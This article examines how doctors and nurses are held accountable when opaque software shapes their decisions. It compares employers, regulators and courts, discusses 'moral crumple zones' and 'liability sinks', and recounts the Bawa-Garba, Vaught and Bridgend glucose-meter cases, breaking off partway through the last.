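# How health professionals are held accountable when opaque information systems shape their decisions

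## Who judges health professionals, and by what standards

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists are licensed and held accountable as individuals. When a patient comes to harm, the clinician may have to explain what they did to their employer, the professional regulator (which issues licences and can take them away), a civil court and a criminal court. These arrangements took shape when the information behind a decision came mostly from the patient, the paper chart and the clinician's own training. Much of it now comes through software, such as electronic records, prescribing alerts, risk scores and artificial intelligence (AI) models, but the bodies that judge clinicians still ask mainly about the person who made the decision. Some of this software is opaque, meaning that its user cannot find out how it reached its output.

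### One error before four forums

In an invented case, a hospital doctor, Dr A, admits a 71-year-old woman with a severe infection late at night. Dr A orders gentamicin, an antibiotic that can injure the kidneys and that doctors give more sparingly to patients whose kidneys already work badly. The prescribing software proposes a full dose based on a kidney test from three weeks earlier. That evening's result, which is much worse, is under another tab. No warning appears, and Dr A accepts the dose. Nurses give it for three days, the patient's kidneys fail, and she dies.

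| Forum | Who brings the case | What they must prove | Standard of proof | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, UK | Hospital managers | Misconduct or poor performance | Reasonable belief after a fair investigation | Warning, retraining, dismissal |
| Employer, US | Hospital or practice | Often nothing, unless a contract or union agreement requires a cause | Varies with the contract | Retraining, dismissal, loss of the right to treat patients there |
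| Regulator, UK (doctors) | General Medical Council | The facts, and that fitness to practise is impaired now | More likely than not, for the facts | Warning, conditions, suspension, removal from the register |
| Regulator, US | State medical board | A breach of the state's Medical Practice Act | More likely than not, or "clear and convincing", by state | Reprimand, fine, probation, restriction, suspension, revocation |
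| Civil court, UK | Patient or family | Care below the standard, which caused harm | More likely than not | Damages |
| Civil court, US | Patient or family | Care below the standard, which caused harm | More likely than not | Damages |
| Criminal court, England and Wales | Crown Prosecution Service | Gross negligence manslaughter | Beyond reasonable doubt | Up to life imprisonment |
| Criminal court, US | Usually a state or county prosecutor | Homicide by recklessness or criminal negligence, as state law defines it | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, probation, fine |

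Employers act fastest and have the least to prove, and courts have treated losing a job as less serious than losing a licence. When a California court raised the standard of proof for disciplining doctors in *Ettinger v. Board of Medical Quality Assurance* (1982), it contrasted a licence with "mere termination of state employment". The law firm Nossaman quotes the passage in *Court of Appeal Chips Away at Constitutional Rights of Professional Licensees*.

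The General Medical Council (GMC), the British regulator, can send a doctor before an independent tribunal, run by the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service (MPTS), to decide whether her fitness to practise is impaired. Under the GMC's *Decision making principles in fitness to practise (Doctors)* (2023), fitness to practise means the ability to practise safely and effectively, and the decision depends on the risk the doctor poses now rather than at the time of the error. If Dr A has understood her mistake and changed how she works, the GMC will probably see no need to act on patient safety grounds, even though a patient died. It may still act if the matter is serious enough to damage public trust in doctors.

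Few complaints reach a tribunal. In 2025 the GMC assessed 13,465 concerns and closed 12,146 at the first stage. Tribunals heard 160 cases and found impairment in 124. In those cases they struck off 48 doctors, suspended 68 and placed conditions on seven. More than nine in ten tribunal cases involved misconduct (the GMC gives dishonesty and sexual misconduct as examples), a criminal conviction, or both. It is hard to tell from these figures how many cases began with a clinical mistake, because in the GMC's *Referral for a hearing at the MPTS* misconduct also includes serious clinical concerns and gross negligence.

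Since 24 November 2025 these tribunals have chosen sanctions from bands, much as criminal judges use sentencing guidelines. The tribunal rates the risk to the public as lower, medium or higher, and must consider the doctor's working environment when it does so (Wiltshire, Anderson and Slack, 2025, *Sanctions overhaul for doctors*). In Dr A's case, that environment could include a hospital's badly configured software.

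An American medical board decides whether the doctor broke state law. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline* lists failure to meet the accepted standard of care and inadequate record keeping among the usual examples of unprofessional conduct. The standard of proof depends on the state. *Ettinger* requires clear and convincing proof before a California board can suspend or revoke a licence, while the court in *Rucker v. Michigan Board of Medicine* held that a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, was enough. The Kansas Attorney General explains that clear and convincing evidence lies between a preponderance and proof beyond reasonable doubt. So if an audit log (the automatic record of who opened what, and when) shows that Dr A probably never looked at the evening's result, but the evidence is not clear and convincing, she might lose her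 licence in Michigan but not in California.

In the civil court, the family would have to show that Dr A fell below the standard of care expected of a reasonably competent professional in the circumstances, and that her lapse caused the death. English judges apply the test from *Bolam* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept what she did, even if others would not. American courts also rely heavily on expert witnesses to establish what competent practice requires. The English standard makes no allowance for inexperience, and in *Wilsher* (1987) the Court of Appeal refused to lower it for a trainee. Poor training is also no answer to an allegation of breach, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*. Dr A therefore could not defend herself by saying that nobody had shown her how the software selected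 its blood results.

Poor training can count in Dr A's favour at a criminal trial, where the threshold is far higher. Prosecutors in England and Wales must prove that she owed the patient a duty of care and breached it; that the breach foreseeably created a serious and obvious risk of death; that it caused the death; and that her conduct was "truly exceptionally bad". In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an optometrist, Honey Rose, and held that a jury must judge the risk by what the defendant knew at the time, not by what she would have learned had she done her job properly. If Dr A never opened the tab with the evening's result, that omission is her main problem in the civil court but partly protects her in the criminal one, because a result she never saw cannot make the risk obvious to her. Other clear warnings still might.

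The hospital itself can be charged with corporate manslaughter. But prosecutors must show that senior management's part was a substantial element of the breach, according to Browne Jacobson's *Corporate and gross negligence manslaughter in the health and social care sector* (2025). A software setting chosen by a technical team may not meet that test.

The outcome in one of the four forums can also affect proceedings in another. A criminal conviction is a ground for finding that a British doctor's fitness to practise is impaired. According to the FSMB, some American boards open an investigation once a doctor has a certain number of malpractice settlements, although insurers sometimes settle for reasons unrelated to the merits of the claim.

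### How software enters the decision

Software affected Dr A's decision in three ways. It displayed one blood result but left another out of view, it recommended a dose, and it let the order through, though a stricter setting would have blocked it until she confirmed the kidney test. Displaying or withholding information changes what a clinician knows, and blocking an order changes what she can do unless she can override the block. Recommendations are harder to classify because she can refuse them. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, describe the standard design for AI in clinical decision support (software that gives a clinician alerts, scores or advice about a particular patient) as one in which the clinician either accepts the recommendation unchanged or replaces it with her own decision.

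That design keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. It is the common safeguard for medical AI, and guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a health professional to take the final decision. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on automation, observed in the University of Miami School of Law's summary of her work, *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, that the phrase offers an assurance that human judgement can always override the machine's, but that shared control is more complicated in practice. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. This bias may lead a reviewer to approve a bad recommendation in good faith, and researchers have measured it in experiments with clinicians.

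Dr A could not see that the software had used an old test, and there are several possible reasons. The dose may have come from a machine-learning model so complex that even its builders could not trace the reasons for a particular output, or the vendor may treat the formula as a trade secret. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) reports both obstacles in its literature review, along with non-disclosure agreements. Or the rule may have been simple, but nobody wrote it down where a doctor would find it, which can happen with software that doesn't use AI. Poor documentation can also hide a model's known weaknesses. In an example from Lawton and colleagues, a clinician does not know that a diabetes tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups, because she knows nothing about the data behind it.

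The remedy depends on why a system is opaque. A court can order a company to disclose a formula, and a hospital can write a better manual, but neither step makes a very complex model intelligible to the doctor using it.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

People often blame the operator when something goes wrong, even if the operator had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

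Her examples come from outside medicine. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, and part of the reactor core melted. They had misread the situation, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. Newspapers reported human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots had to take control. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One pilot raised the nose during a stall instead of lowering it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on that aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

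Elish connects this habit with the US aviation rule that the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it, however much of the flying the computers do. Control has spread across engineers, software and crew, but the pilot is still the one responsible. The English rule that a health professional takes the final decision is similar.

Elish chose two accidents that illustrate a pattern, but they don't show how common it is, and she writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample from medicine. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technician's screen indicated that the machine had delivered no dose, so the technician gave another. People blamed the software and sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the operator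 had no way of knowing about the fault, that the machine had failed to perform as designed, and that months of inquiry had passed before the story became public. If she is right that these facts made the difference, clinicians are most exposed to blame when the software works as its designers intended and they could have seen a sign of trouble. Dr A, who could have seen the evening's result by opening another tab, fits this description closely.

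Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to law. They define a liability sink as a person who absorbs legal liability for harm caused largely by a system that others built or chose, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine. (Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.) They argue that an injured patient in England would sensibly sue the doctor rather than the software company. To sue the company, the patient would have to identify and prove a defect in the product, which is expensive when the product is opaque, and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to cover software that comes without hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the doctor's employer, which can pay, is vicariously liable.

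So the hospital usually pays, but only on the basis that the doctor was at fault. She could in principle then seek a contribution from the company, but she would face the same difficulties of proof, and the contract may have excluded the claim. Lawton and colleagues base this argument on incentives, not on decided cases about AI, so it only predicts who is likely to be held liable.

They also worry about what happens to the clinician afterwards. People recover from a serious error partly by learning from it, and it is hard to learn from a recommendation that nobody can explain. The lack of an explanation could also hurt a doctor before the GMC, which looks for evidence that she has understood the problem and dealt with it.

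### Knowledge, control and the choice to rely

A person is usually to blame only if she knew, or should have known, what she was doing, and could have acted differently. An opaque system reduces a health professional's knowledge and control, but she must still answer fully for her decision. All four forums face this problem. Bagave and colleagues cite C. Ewuoso's argument that health professionals cannot be completely accountable for decisions they take with a black-box AI, because accountability requires control over the decision and awareness of its consequences.

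The opposing view, which has a good deal of common sense behind it, is that a professional who chooses to rely on a tool answers for that choice. Doctors have long used devices whose workings they could not describe, such as machines that interpret heart tracings. They need a sound idea of when the device goes wrong. Dr A knew that gentamicin is dangerous to failing kidneys, knew that her patient was gravely ill, and could have opened the tab. Somebody must also be able to face the family, explain the decision and work differently afterwards, and software can do none of this. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society cannot hold machines to account in a way that serves justice. Regulators' policies on AI also tend to hold the professional responsible.

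This argument holds only to the extent that Dr A had a real choice. She did not buy the software or set its defaults, and she may have had no other way to prescribe. If nobody told her that the software could use a three-week-old test result, she never decided to run that risk. She also cannot check every output from scratch without losing the time that the software should save. Lawton and colleagues point out that when her judgement differs from an opaque recommendation, she must either trust the recommendation as she would a knowledgeable colleague or set it aside.

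They would prefer systems that predict the effects of each treatment and leave the decision to a conversation between clinician and patient. They argue that clinicians could more comfortably accept liability for such a decision because they would understand it and have a real part in making it. Bagave and colleagues want joint accountability among everyone whose work shaped the decision, partly to prevent scapegoating. Dr A would still be accountable for the unopened tab, but whoever let the software fall back on an old result, and whoever knew about this and did not tell the doctors, would also be questioned.

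## A doctor and a nurse punished after errors in which computer systems played a part

Juries have convicted a doctor and a nurse of homicide offences after patients died in hospitals where a computer system had failed or had not prevented a mistake. Hadiza Bawa-Garba was a junior doctor in Leicester, England, when a six-year-old boy in her care died of sepsis in 2011. RaDonda Vaught was a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, when she gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017. Neither case involved AI, but both women, like Dr A, missed information that was available to them, and both worked with systems they had not chosen and could not change.

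### Leicester, 18 February 2011

Bawa-Garba was a trainee paediatrician who had recently returned from 14 months of maternity leave. According to the BBC's *The struck off doctor*, she had expected to spend the day on a general ward but volunteered to cover the Children's Assessment Unit because its assigned doctor was away on a course. She also carried the pager for urgent calls on four floors, and one call took her out of the morning handover. The consultant in charge, Stephen O'Riordan, had not realised he was on call, and he was teaching in Warwick. Another consultant, who had her own duties elsewhere in the hospital, had offered to help if needed.

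Jack Adcock arrived at about 10.15 am, limp and unresponsive after a night of vomiting and diarrhoea. He had Down's syndrome and had undergone surgery for a heart defect. His pneumonia led to septic shock, a failure of the circulation that damages the organs. The Court of Appeal's *Hadiza Bawa-Garba v The Queen* (2016) gives the times of the day's events and reports that experts later put his risk of death on arrival at between 4 and 20.8 per cent.

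At about 10.45 am Bawa-Garba examined Jack, sent blood to the laboratory and asked for a chest X-ray. A quicker test showed that his blood was too acidic and his lactate was 11 (about 2 is normal). High lactate is a sign that the tissues are short of oxygen. She gave him fluids and diagnosed gastroenteritis with dehydration.

He then seemed to get better. He sat up and laughed during the X-ray at 12.01 pm, and when Bawa-Garba pricked his finger for a second quick test, he pulled away. The acidity had improved, but she had not collected enough blood to measure the lactate again. Jack's mother also thought he was recovering.

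When Bawa-Garba looked for the laboratory results, about an hour and a half after sending the blood, the computer system was down across the whole hospital. The Judiciary of England and Wales' press summary, *Bawa-Garba (Appellant) v General Medical Council (Respondent)* (2018), calls the system "I Lab". The failure delayed the results and disabled the alerts that normally marked abnormal ones on the screen. She asked another doctor on her team to chase the results and took over some of that doctor's tasks, so she had less help with the other patients.

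Between noon and 3 pm she was busy with other children, including a baby who needed a lumbar puncture. Nobody told her that Jack's X-ray was ready. She looked at it at 3 pm, saw a chest infection and prescribed antibiotics, which the nurses gave an hour later. Her defence said at trial that an agency nurse, Isabel Amaro, had turned off Jack's oxygen monitor without telling her, and had not mentioned his high temperature or how often his nappies needed changing.

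At about 4.15 pm Bawa-Garba finally reached someone who could read her the results by telephone. She was listening for CRP, a marker of infection, and circled it when it came back far too high. She did not notice that creatinine and urea were also high, which pointed to failing kidneys. A working alert system might have marked those results for her, but over the telephone she had to spot them herself.

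O'Riordan arrived for the 4.30 pm handover. Bawa-Garba told him about the CRP and the pneumonia, but also that Jack was much improved and "bouncing about". She says she gave him the lactate figure. He later wrote in the notes that she had not stressed it. He did not go to see Jack, and when they spoke again at 6.30 pm she raised no concerns.

Jack moved to another ward at about 7 pm. There, after asking a nurse, his mother gave him his usual heart medicine, enalapril. Bawa-Garba had deliberately left it off his chart because it could lower his blood pressure. His heart failed at 7.45 pm. Bawa-Garba ran in and briefly halted the resuscitation because she mistook him for another boy, who had a do-not-resuscitate order. Experts agreed that the interruption made no difference. Jack died at 9.20 pm.

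The computer failure explains only part of what went wrong. Bawa-Garba had the alarming lactate result within the first hour or so, from a test that did not depend on the laboratory system, and she never asked a consultant to examine the boy. But the failure deprived her of a colleague's help. Because of it, results that might have changed her diagnosis also arrived hours late, without the prompts that might have stopped her from overlooking two of them.

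### From the hospital's inquiry to the Court of Appeal

The hospital trust investigated within months. In its report, it criticised Bawa-Garba and the nurses, identified six root causes, and set out 23 recommendations and 79 actions. It recommended, among other things, better visual prompts about abnormal blood results. Bawa-Garba kept working at the hospital, at first under closer supervision.

In 2012 prosecutors told her they would not charge her. At the inquest in 2013, an expert testified that Jack would not have died when he did if he had received the right treatment. Prosecutors reviewed their decision after the inquest and charged her in December 2014. At the trial in 2015, they argued that any competent junior doctor would have recognised shock from Jack's symptoms, history and initial blood tests.

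In her defence, Bawa-Garba said the laboratory results came so late because of the computer failure. Her lawyers also argued that if Jack was already beyond saving when she received the results, anything she missed in them could not have caused his death. The prosecution's own expert could not be sure that Jack could still have been saved at 3 pm. Mr Justice Nicol told the jurors that they could convict if her gross negligence had significantly contributed to Jack's death or had led him to die significantly sooner.

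The jurors did not see the trust's report, because prosecution and defence had agreed to leave it out. Nicol told them to set aside any feeling that the hospital was at fault and to concentrate on what each defendant had done. Hassan, Bower and Mellor report in *When medical treatment becomes a crime* that the jurors convicted Bawa-Garba of gross negligence manslaughter by ten votes to two. The jury also convicted Amaro and acquitted the ward sister.

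The judge gave the hospital's problems more weight when he passed sentence. He accepted that the comment that Bawa-Garba shared responsibility with others might have some force, and that the trial could explore those issues only to a limited extent. He gave her a suspended sentence of two years' imprisonment. In 2016 the Court of Appeal refused her permission to challenge the conviction.

A medical practitioners tribunal then considered whether she could remain a doctor. It found her fitness to practise impaired, but only because public confidence and professional standards required that finding. She had corrected her clinical failings and practised safely for almost four years, and the tribunal thought she was no more likely than any other reasonably competent doctor to lapse again.

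In June 2017 the tribunal suspended the doctor for 12 months and rejected the GMC's request for erasure, which means removal from the medical register. It took account of the IT failures that had left abnormal results unmarked, the difficulty of accessing data at the bedside, the staff shortages, the poor handover, the failings of other staff and the lack of any automatic review by a consultant. Against her, it considered that her own failings were numerous and had continued for hours, and that she had not sought senior help.

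The General Medical Council (GMC) appealed because it believed the tribunal had wrongly revisited the criminal court's findings (*Our appeal of the original sanction*). The High Court agreed and erased Dr Bawa-Garba from the medical register in January 2018. In *General Medical Council v Dr Bawa-Garba* (2018), Mr Justice Ouseley reasoned that a tribunal must accept both a conviction and the basis for it. The jury had heard about most of the hospital's failures and had still found her conduct "truly exceptionally bad". He held that those failures could reduce her culpability, but not below that level.

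Her barrister had argued that the hospital's safety nets should have caught her errors before they did serious harm. Equally bad errors might have led to no proceedings on a day when the nets were working. Ouseley saw force in this, but held that a gap in the safety net did not reduce a doctor's personal responsibility. He accepted that the computer failure had added to the strain on her, but wrote that nobody had suggested such a day was wholly out of the ordinary for a trainee of her seniority.

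Seven months later the Court of Appeal restored the suspension in *Bawa-Garba v GMC* (2018). It said the jury had to decide whether she was guilty of a past crime, while the tribunal had to decide what would protect the public in future. Some cases of gross negligence manslaughter are also much worse than others, and the judges called her sentence "conspicuously light". The tribunal could take the hospital's failures into account, just as Nicol could when he sentenced her. The High Court had said there was no presumption in favour of erasure after such a conviction, but the Court of Appeal found that it had in effect applied one.

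The two courts disagreed less than the outcomes suggest. Both treated the jury's verdict as binding and accepted that a hospital's failures could lower a doctor's culpability to some degree, but they differed over whether public confidence could survive a lesser sanction than erasure. In England, then, a broken computer system can help a doctor keep her licence more easily than it can help her avoid a conviction. Neither ruling did much to help a doctor at the earlier stage, when a jury is deciding guilt, and the Court of Appeal called the trust's failures "only ever of peripheral relevance" to that question.

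### Nashville, 26 December 2017

Charlene Murphey, 75, was recovering from bleeding in the brain when she went for a scan at Vanderbilt. She told the staff she was claustrophobic, and a doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The radiology nurses declined to give it because they thought someone would have to monitor her afterwards. Murphey's own nurse said monitoring was unnecessary and asked Vaught to go and give the drug. Vaught was the "help-all" nurse that day, a role with no written job description, and she was also training a new colleague.

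She went to an automated dispensing cabinet, a locked, computerised store of drugs on the ward. These cabinets normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order, but nurses can use an override to skip the wait in an emergency.

Vaught could not find Versed under Murphey's name. The University of Florida's (2022) summary of the case states that the order did not appear in the cabinet. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, citing court documents, instead states that she typed "VE" without realising that she should have searched for the generic name, midazolam.

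The difference affects how much the technology was to blame. If the order was missing, the technology failed. If the order was there under another name, the cabinet worked as designed, but its design made it easy for a nurse who had heard the doctor use a different name to conclude that the order was missing. The cabinet's records favour the second explanation because they show that a pharmacist approved the order at 2.49 pm, ten minutes before Vaught took out a drug, though they do not prove what she saw on the screen.

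Vaught used the override, which opened a much longer list, and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet showed vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. She was talking to the trainee as she searched, and she selected the first drug on the list.

Vaught then missed several chances to notice the error. *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*, by the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, mentions visible warnings on the vial and on the cabinet's screen. She read the mixing directions on the back of the vial but did not check the drug's name again. Versed comes as a liquid, so the powder was a sign that something was wrong. She wrote "Versed" on the bag, gave the injection and left without monitoring the patient.

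The radiology staff could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. A technician guessed that about half an hour passed before a porter found her unresponsive. The staff restarted her heart, but her brain had little chance of recovery, and she died early the next morning.

Murphey's own nurse recognised the mistake when she looked at the vial in the bag. Vaught then told the doctor and the nurse practitioner what she had done. By her account, she also asked her manager about recording the injection and learned that the new computer system would add it to the patient's medication record. Federal inspectors later found no entry for it in the chart. The cabinet had logged the withdrawal, and Vaught did not dispute it. In other prosecutions, however, the main issue has been whether a machine's records were reliable.

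### How routine the override was

Prosecutors based the most serious charge, reckless homicide, on the override. At the trial in 2022, Leanna Craft, who trained nurses in the neurological intensive care unit, testified that nurses commonly used overrides because the cabinets were often slow to release drugs. Terry Bosen, the hospital's medication safety officer, agreed that the cabinets had technical problems in the year Murphey died, but said that staff had resolved them some weeks before her death. The Advisory Board (2022) reported both witnesses' testimony.

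Their accounts are compatible. Nurses who have spent months overriding a slow machine may keep doing so after it is repaired, especially if the override still works and nobody objects. But Craft's description of a general habit does not show how often nurses used overrides to obtain a sedative for a routine scan. Vanderbilt's policy allowed staff to take a high-risk drug without a pharmacist's review only if delay would harm the patient. Delay would not have harmed Murphey, though the scanning department had a full schedule and was ready to send her back to the ward if nobody brought the drug.

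Evidence that everyone used overrides also did not explain why Vaught had not read the label. Assistant District Attorney Chad Jackson told the jury that she had had "multiple chances" to just pay attention. Her lawyer, Peter Strianse, replied that she could not have acted recklessly if she believed she had the right drug, and that the hospital was scapegoating her for its problems with the cabinets.

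The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of negligent homicide and of gross neglect of an impaired adult, according to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions. Jurors do not give reasons, but the split verdict would fit a view that she missed a danger she should have noticed, rather than seeing it and carrying on. In May 2022 the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

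By then Vaught had lost her job and her licence. Vanderbilt dismissed her about a week after the death. In October 2018 the Tennessee Department of Health, which investigates complaints for the state's nursing board, decided to take no action against her. It reversed that decision in 2019, after her arrest, and the board revoked her licence in 2021. The case had become notorious in the meantime, but the facts of the injection had not changed.

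Vaught's override also differed from the kind that some lawmakers now want to protect, in which a clinician rejects an AI system's advice. She bypassed a check by another person. But constant overrides of either kind could be a sign to hospital managers that the system is getting in the way of staff's work, or that staff have stopped noticing what it protects them from.

### Who could have changed the systems

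Bawa-Garba could not repair the laboratory computers, and Vaught could not decide which drugs the cabinet released on an override. Their hospitals could do these things, or could at least have planned for the failures. The changes the hospitals recommended or made afterwards give some idea of what they could have done earlier.

| Weakness | Who could have dealt with it | Response after the death |
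|---|---|---|
| Abnormal blood results no longer stood out when the computers failed | Leicester hospital trust | Recommended better visual prompts |
| No consultant on the children's unit for most of the day | Leicester hospital trust | Recommended a dedicated consultant presence |
| A doctor returned from long leave to an acute unit | Leicester hospital trust, with the doctor | Recommended a stronger process for returning staff |
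| Nurses could obtain a paralysing drug through an override | Vanderbilt | Removed vecuronium from the cabinets and shrink-wrapped paralysing drugs |
| The "help-all" nurse had no defined duties | Vanderbilt | Defined the role |
| Hospital policy did not cover how to monitor patients after giving a high-risk drug | Vanderbilt | Added weekly chart reviews of medication safety and monitoring |

These remedies are easier to see after a death than before one, and a hospital may have hundreds of other weaknesses that have not yet hurt anybody. Vecuronium also has legitimate emergency uses, and moving it further from the bedside would make it slower to reach. Even so, Vanderbilt could change its cabinets for every nurse, while more care from Vaught would have affected only her own work. Dismissing her did not change the list of drugs that other nurses would see.

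The hospitals faced lighter consequences than the two women did. In Leicester, prosecutors charged a doctor and two nurses but not the hospital trust. Andrew Furlong, who later became the trust's medical director, told the BBC that it had let Jack down.

In Nashville, Vanderbilt failed to report the death to the state health department, although the law required it to. Federal inspectors who visited in the autumn of 2018 concluded that the hospital's failure to reduce the risk of medication errors had put all its patients in immediate jeopardy. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, then threatened to end the hospital's Medicare contract, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. NewsChannel 5 reported that the agency withdrew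 the threat after the hospital submitted an acceptable plan, and that payments continued.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Plan of Correction* opens with a statement that the hospital does not admit the inspectors' findings. No prosecutor charged the hospital, but Vaught, who had admitted her mistake the day she made it, stood trial. An investigator testified at her trial that the hospital bore "heavy" responsibility for the death, and Vanderbilt declined to comment on the testimony, according to KFF Health News.

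The institutions' failures also counted differently for the two women. They helped Bawa-Garba avoid prison and eventually stay on the medical register. Vaught's lawyer used the cabinet problems to contest the charge of recklessness, and this may have worked, but she still lost her licence. One reason may be that Bawa-Garba made a series of judgements about a sick child while the computers were down and colleagues were absent, whereas Vaught made a slip that anyone can understand, while holding a vial labelled with the drug's name.

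### The argument over punishment

A good case for personal sanctions begins with the checks each woman could make without a computer. Vaught needed only to read the front of a vial. Bawa-Garba had seen a child with cold hands and feet who did not flinch when she put a needle into him. Health professionals learn to make such checks partly because equipment fails and colleagues make mistakes. If one failed safeguard excused a clinician from applying the next, patients would lose protection when they most needed it.

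Jack's mother, Nicola Adcock, asked how a doctor whom a jury had convicted after so many errors could be allowed to practise again. She rejected the idea that the prosecution threatened every doctor who made an honest mistake, and pointed to the number of errors in a single day. Patients cannot inspect a hospital's computers or choose which doctor is on duty, so they have to trust the regulator to keep unsafe doctors away. This argument is hard to apply to Bawa-Garba, because the tribunal did not think her unsafe after hearing from two consultants who knew her work.

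ECRI objects on patient-safety grounds that criminal charges will not prevent such errors, because people do not intend them, and will instead lead people to hide them. The first claim seems too strong, since fear of punishment may well persuade a nurse to read a label twice. But making an error is already frightening, even without prosecution. Bawa-Garba told the BBC that after Jack's death she double-checked everything and became slower, a year before the police arrested her.

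The second half is more persuasive, especially when computers are involved. When a results system fails to flag a dangerous value, or a drug cabinet lists the wrong drug first, the person using it may be the only one who knows what happened. If she keeps quiet, the hospital loses its best chance of finding the fault before it harms someone else.

Both women spoke openly and may have suffered for it. Bawa-Garba wrote reflections on the case, as doctors in training should, and discussed her mistakes with O'Riordan in the hospital canteen. He recorded the conversation on a training form, which she refused to sign, and the form was attached to his witness statement for the trial. At the trial, the prosecutor asked her to list her mistakes one after another, and she answered from her reflections. Jonathan Cusack, the consultant who supervised her training, said this use of her reflections had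 made doctors afraid to admit errors.

Cusack was well placed to hear what colleagues thought, but he did not measure how many errors they reported before and after the trial. ECRI's claim is a prediction too. Hospitals also hide things. Vaught admitted her error within hours, but the hospital did not tell the state. In Leicester, Ron Hsu, a public health doctor, led a later review of adult patients who had died and found that nearly a quarter of those in the sample had received unacceptable care. He said that officials had worried about their reputation and asked for the report to be softened. The trust replied that it had sought out problems and made improvements. Hsu's review did not cover children, so it cannot explain Jack's death, but it suggests that protecting individual clinicians would not by itself make hospitals candid.

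Reserving prosecution for the very worst conduct lets other clinicians report errors without fear only if they can tell in advance whether their own conduct could be prosecuted. Bawa-Garba and Vaught each heard from an authority that it would take no action, and in each case that authority later reversed its decision. A colleague who watched either case would have good reason to call a lawyer before filling in an incident report.

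### The Williams review and the GMC's right of appeal

The High Court's decision to strike Bawa-Garba off the medical register caused an outcry among British doctors. The Health Secretary publicly expressed concern the next morning, as the barristers' chambers 7BR (2018) noted. Supporters raised more than £360,000 for her legal costs in about a month. One cardiologist asked the GMC to investigate his own 40-year career, because some of his mistakes had probably contributed to deaths.

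The government commissioned Professor Sir Norman Williams, a surgeon, to review gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare, and he reported in June 2018. Vaughan, Quick and Griffiths (2018) write in *Medical manslaughter* that the review emphasised the need for a clear and consistent understanding of the offence. Clearer guidance might make decisions to prosecute more predictable, though the legal test would still depend on a jury's view of what is exceptionally bad. Williams also recommended that the GMC lose its power to demand doctors' reflective notes when it investigates them, but a criminal court could still obtain the notes.

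His best-known recommendation was to remove the GMC's right to appeal against tribunal decisions it considers too lenient, a right it had used against Bawa-Garba. The government accepted the recommendation at once. If the GMC loses this right, it will no longer be able to ask a judge for erasure after a tribunal has refused it. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators, will still be able to challenge lenient decisions in court.

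The right can't end until Parliament changes the law, and the GMC still had it in 2025, seven years after the government's announcement. The Court of Appeal's ruling has probably made a difference sooner. Under it, a tribunal can weigh a hospital's failures when it chooses a sanction, even if a jury has already heard about them, and the sanctions guidance of November 2025 takes a similar approach. In April 2019, eight years after Jack's death, a tribunal ruled that Bawa-Garba could practise again under conditions.

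## Nurses prosecuted on the records of blood glucose meters

In 2012 and 2013, Claire Cahill and Jade Pugh, nurses on a stroke ward at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend, south Wales, wrote blood sugar readings in patients' paper notes that had no matching results in the hospital's central database. Prosecutors concluded that the nurses had made the readings up, Cahill for six patients and Pugh for four, and charged both with wilful neglect. Both pleaded not guilty. Their trial at Cardiff Crown Court collapsed in October 2015, when the judge ruled that the jury could not hear the database evidence.

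### How a reading reached the database

The hospital used handheld meters and a database, PrecisionWeb, from Abbott. In *R v Cahill; R v Pugh* (2017), the trial judge, Tom Crowther, describes how a reading travelled from a meter to the database. The defence's expert witness, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, also describes this in *Misunderstanding IT* (2018).

1. The nurse scans the barcode on her staff card, then the patient's barcode.
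2. She pricks the patient's finger, puts a drop of blood on a test strip and inserts the strip in the meter, which displays the result.
3. She writes the time and the result in the paper notes. The meter also stores the result in its memory, which holds about 2,000 tests.
4. Later, somebody puts the meter in a dock, and it sends its stored results over the hospital network.
5. Software checks each result. Those in the expected form go into PrecisionWeb. The others go into a separate "reject" folder, where they stay until somebody corrects them by hand.
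6. PrecisionWeb sends its results through another program to the electronic patient record.

After the third step, the nurse has everything she needs to treat the patient. If something goes wrong later, a test she did properly could be missing from the database without her knowing.

One cause was a common shortcut in which a nurse in a hurry scanned her own card twice. This was possible because the hospital had not switched on a feature that would have required a valid patient number. The meter still gave a correct reading, but the system rejected the result because it was not linked to a patient. Thimbleby counted about 700 of these double scans under 200 staff numbers, a quarter of the staff numbers in the database. Prosecutors planned to use the practice as evidence of the nurses' bad character. Thimbleby thought it more likely that the nurses did not know it mattered, since so many of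 them did it and nobody had corrected them.

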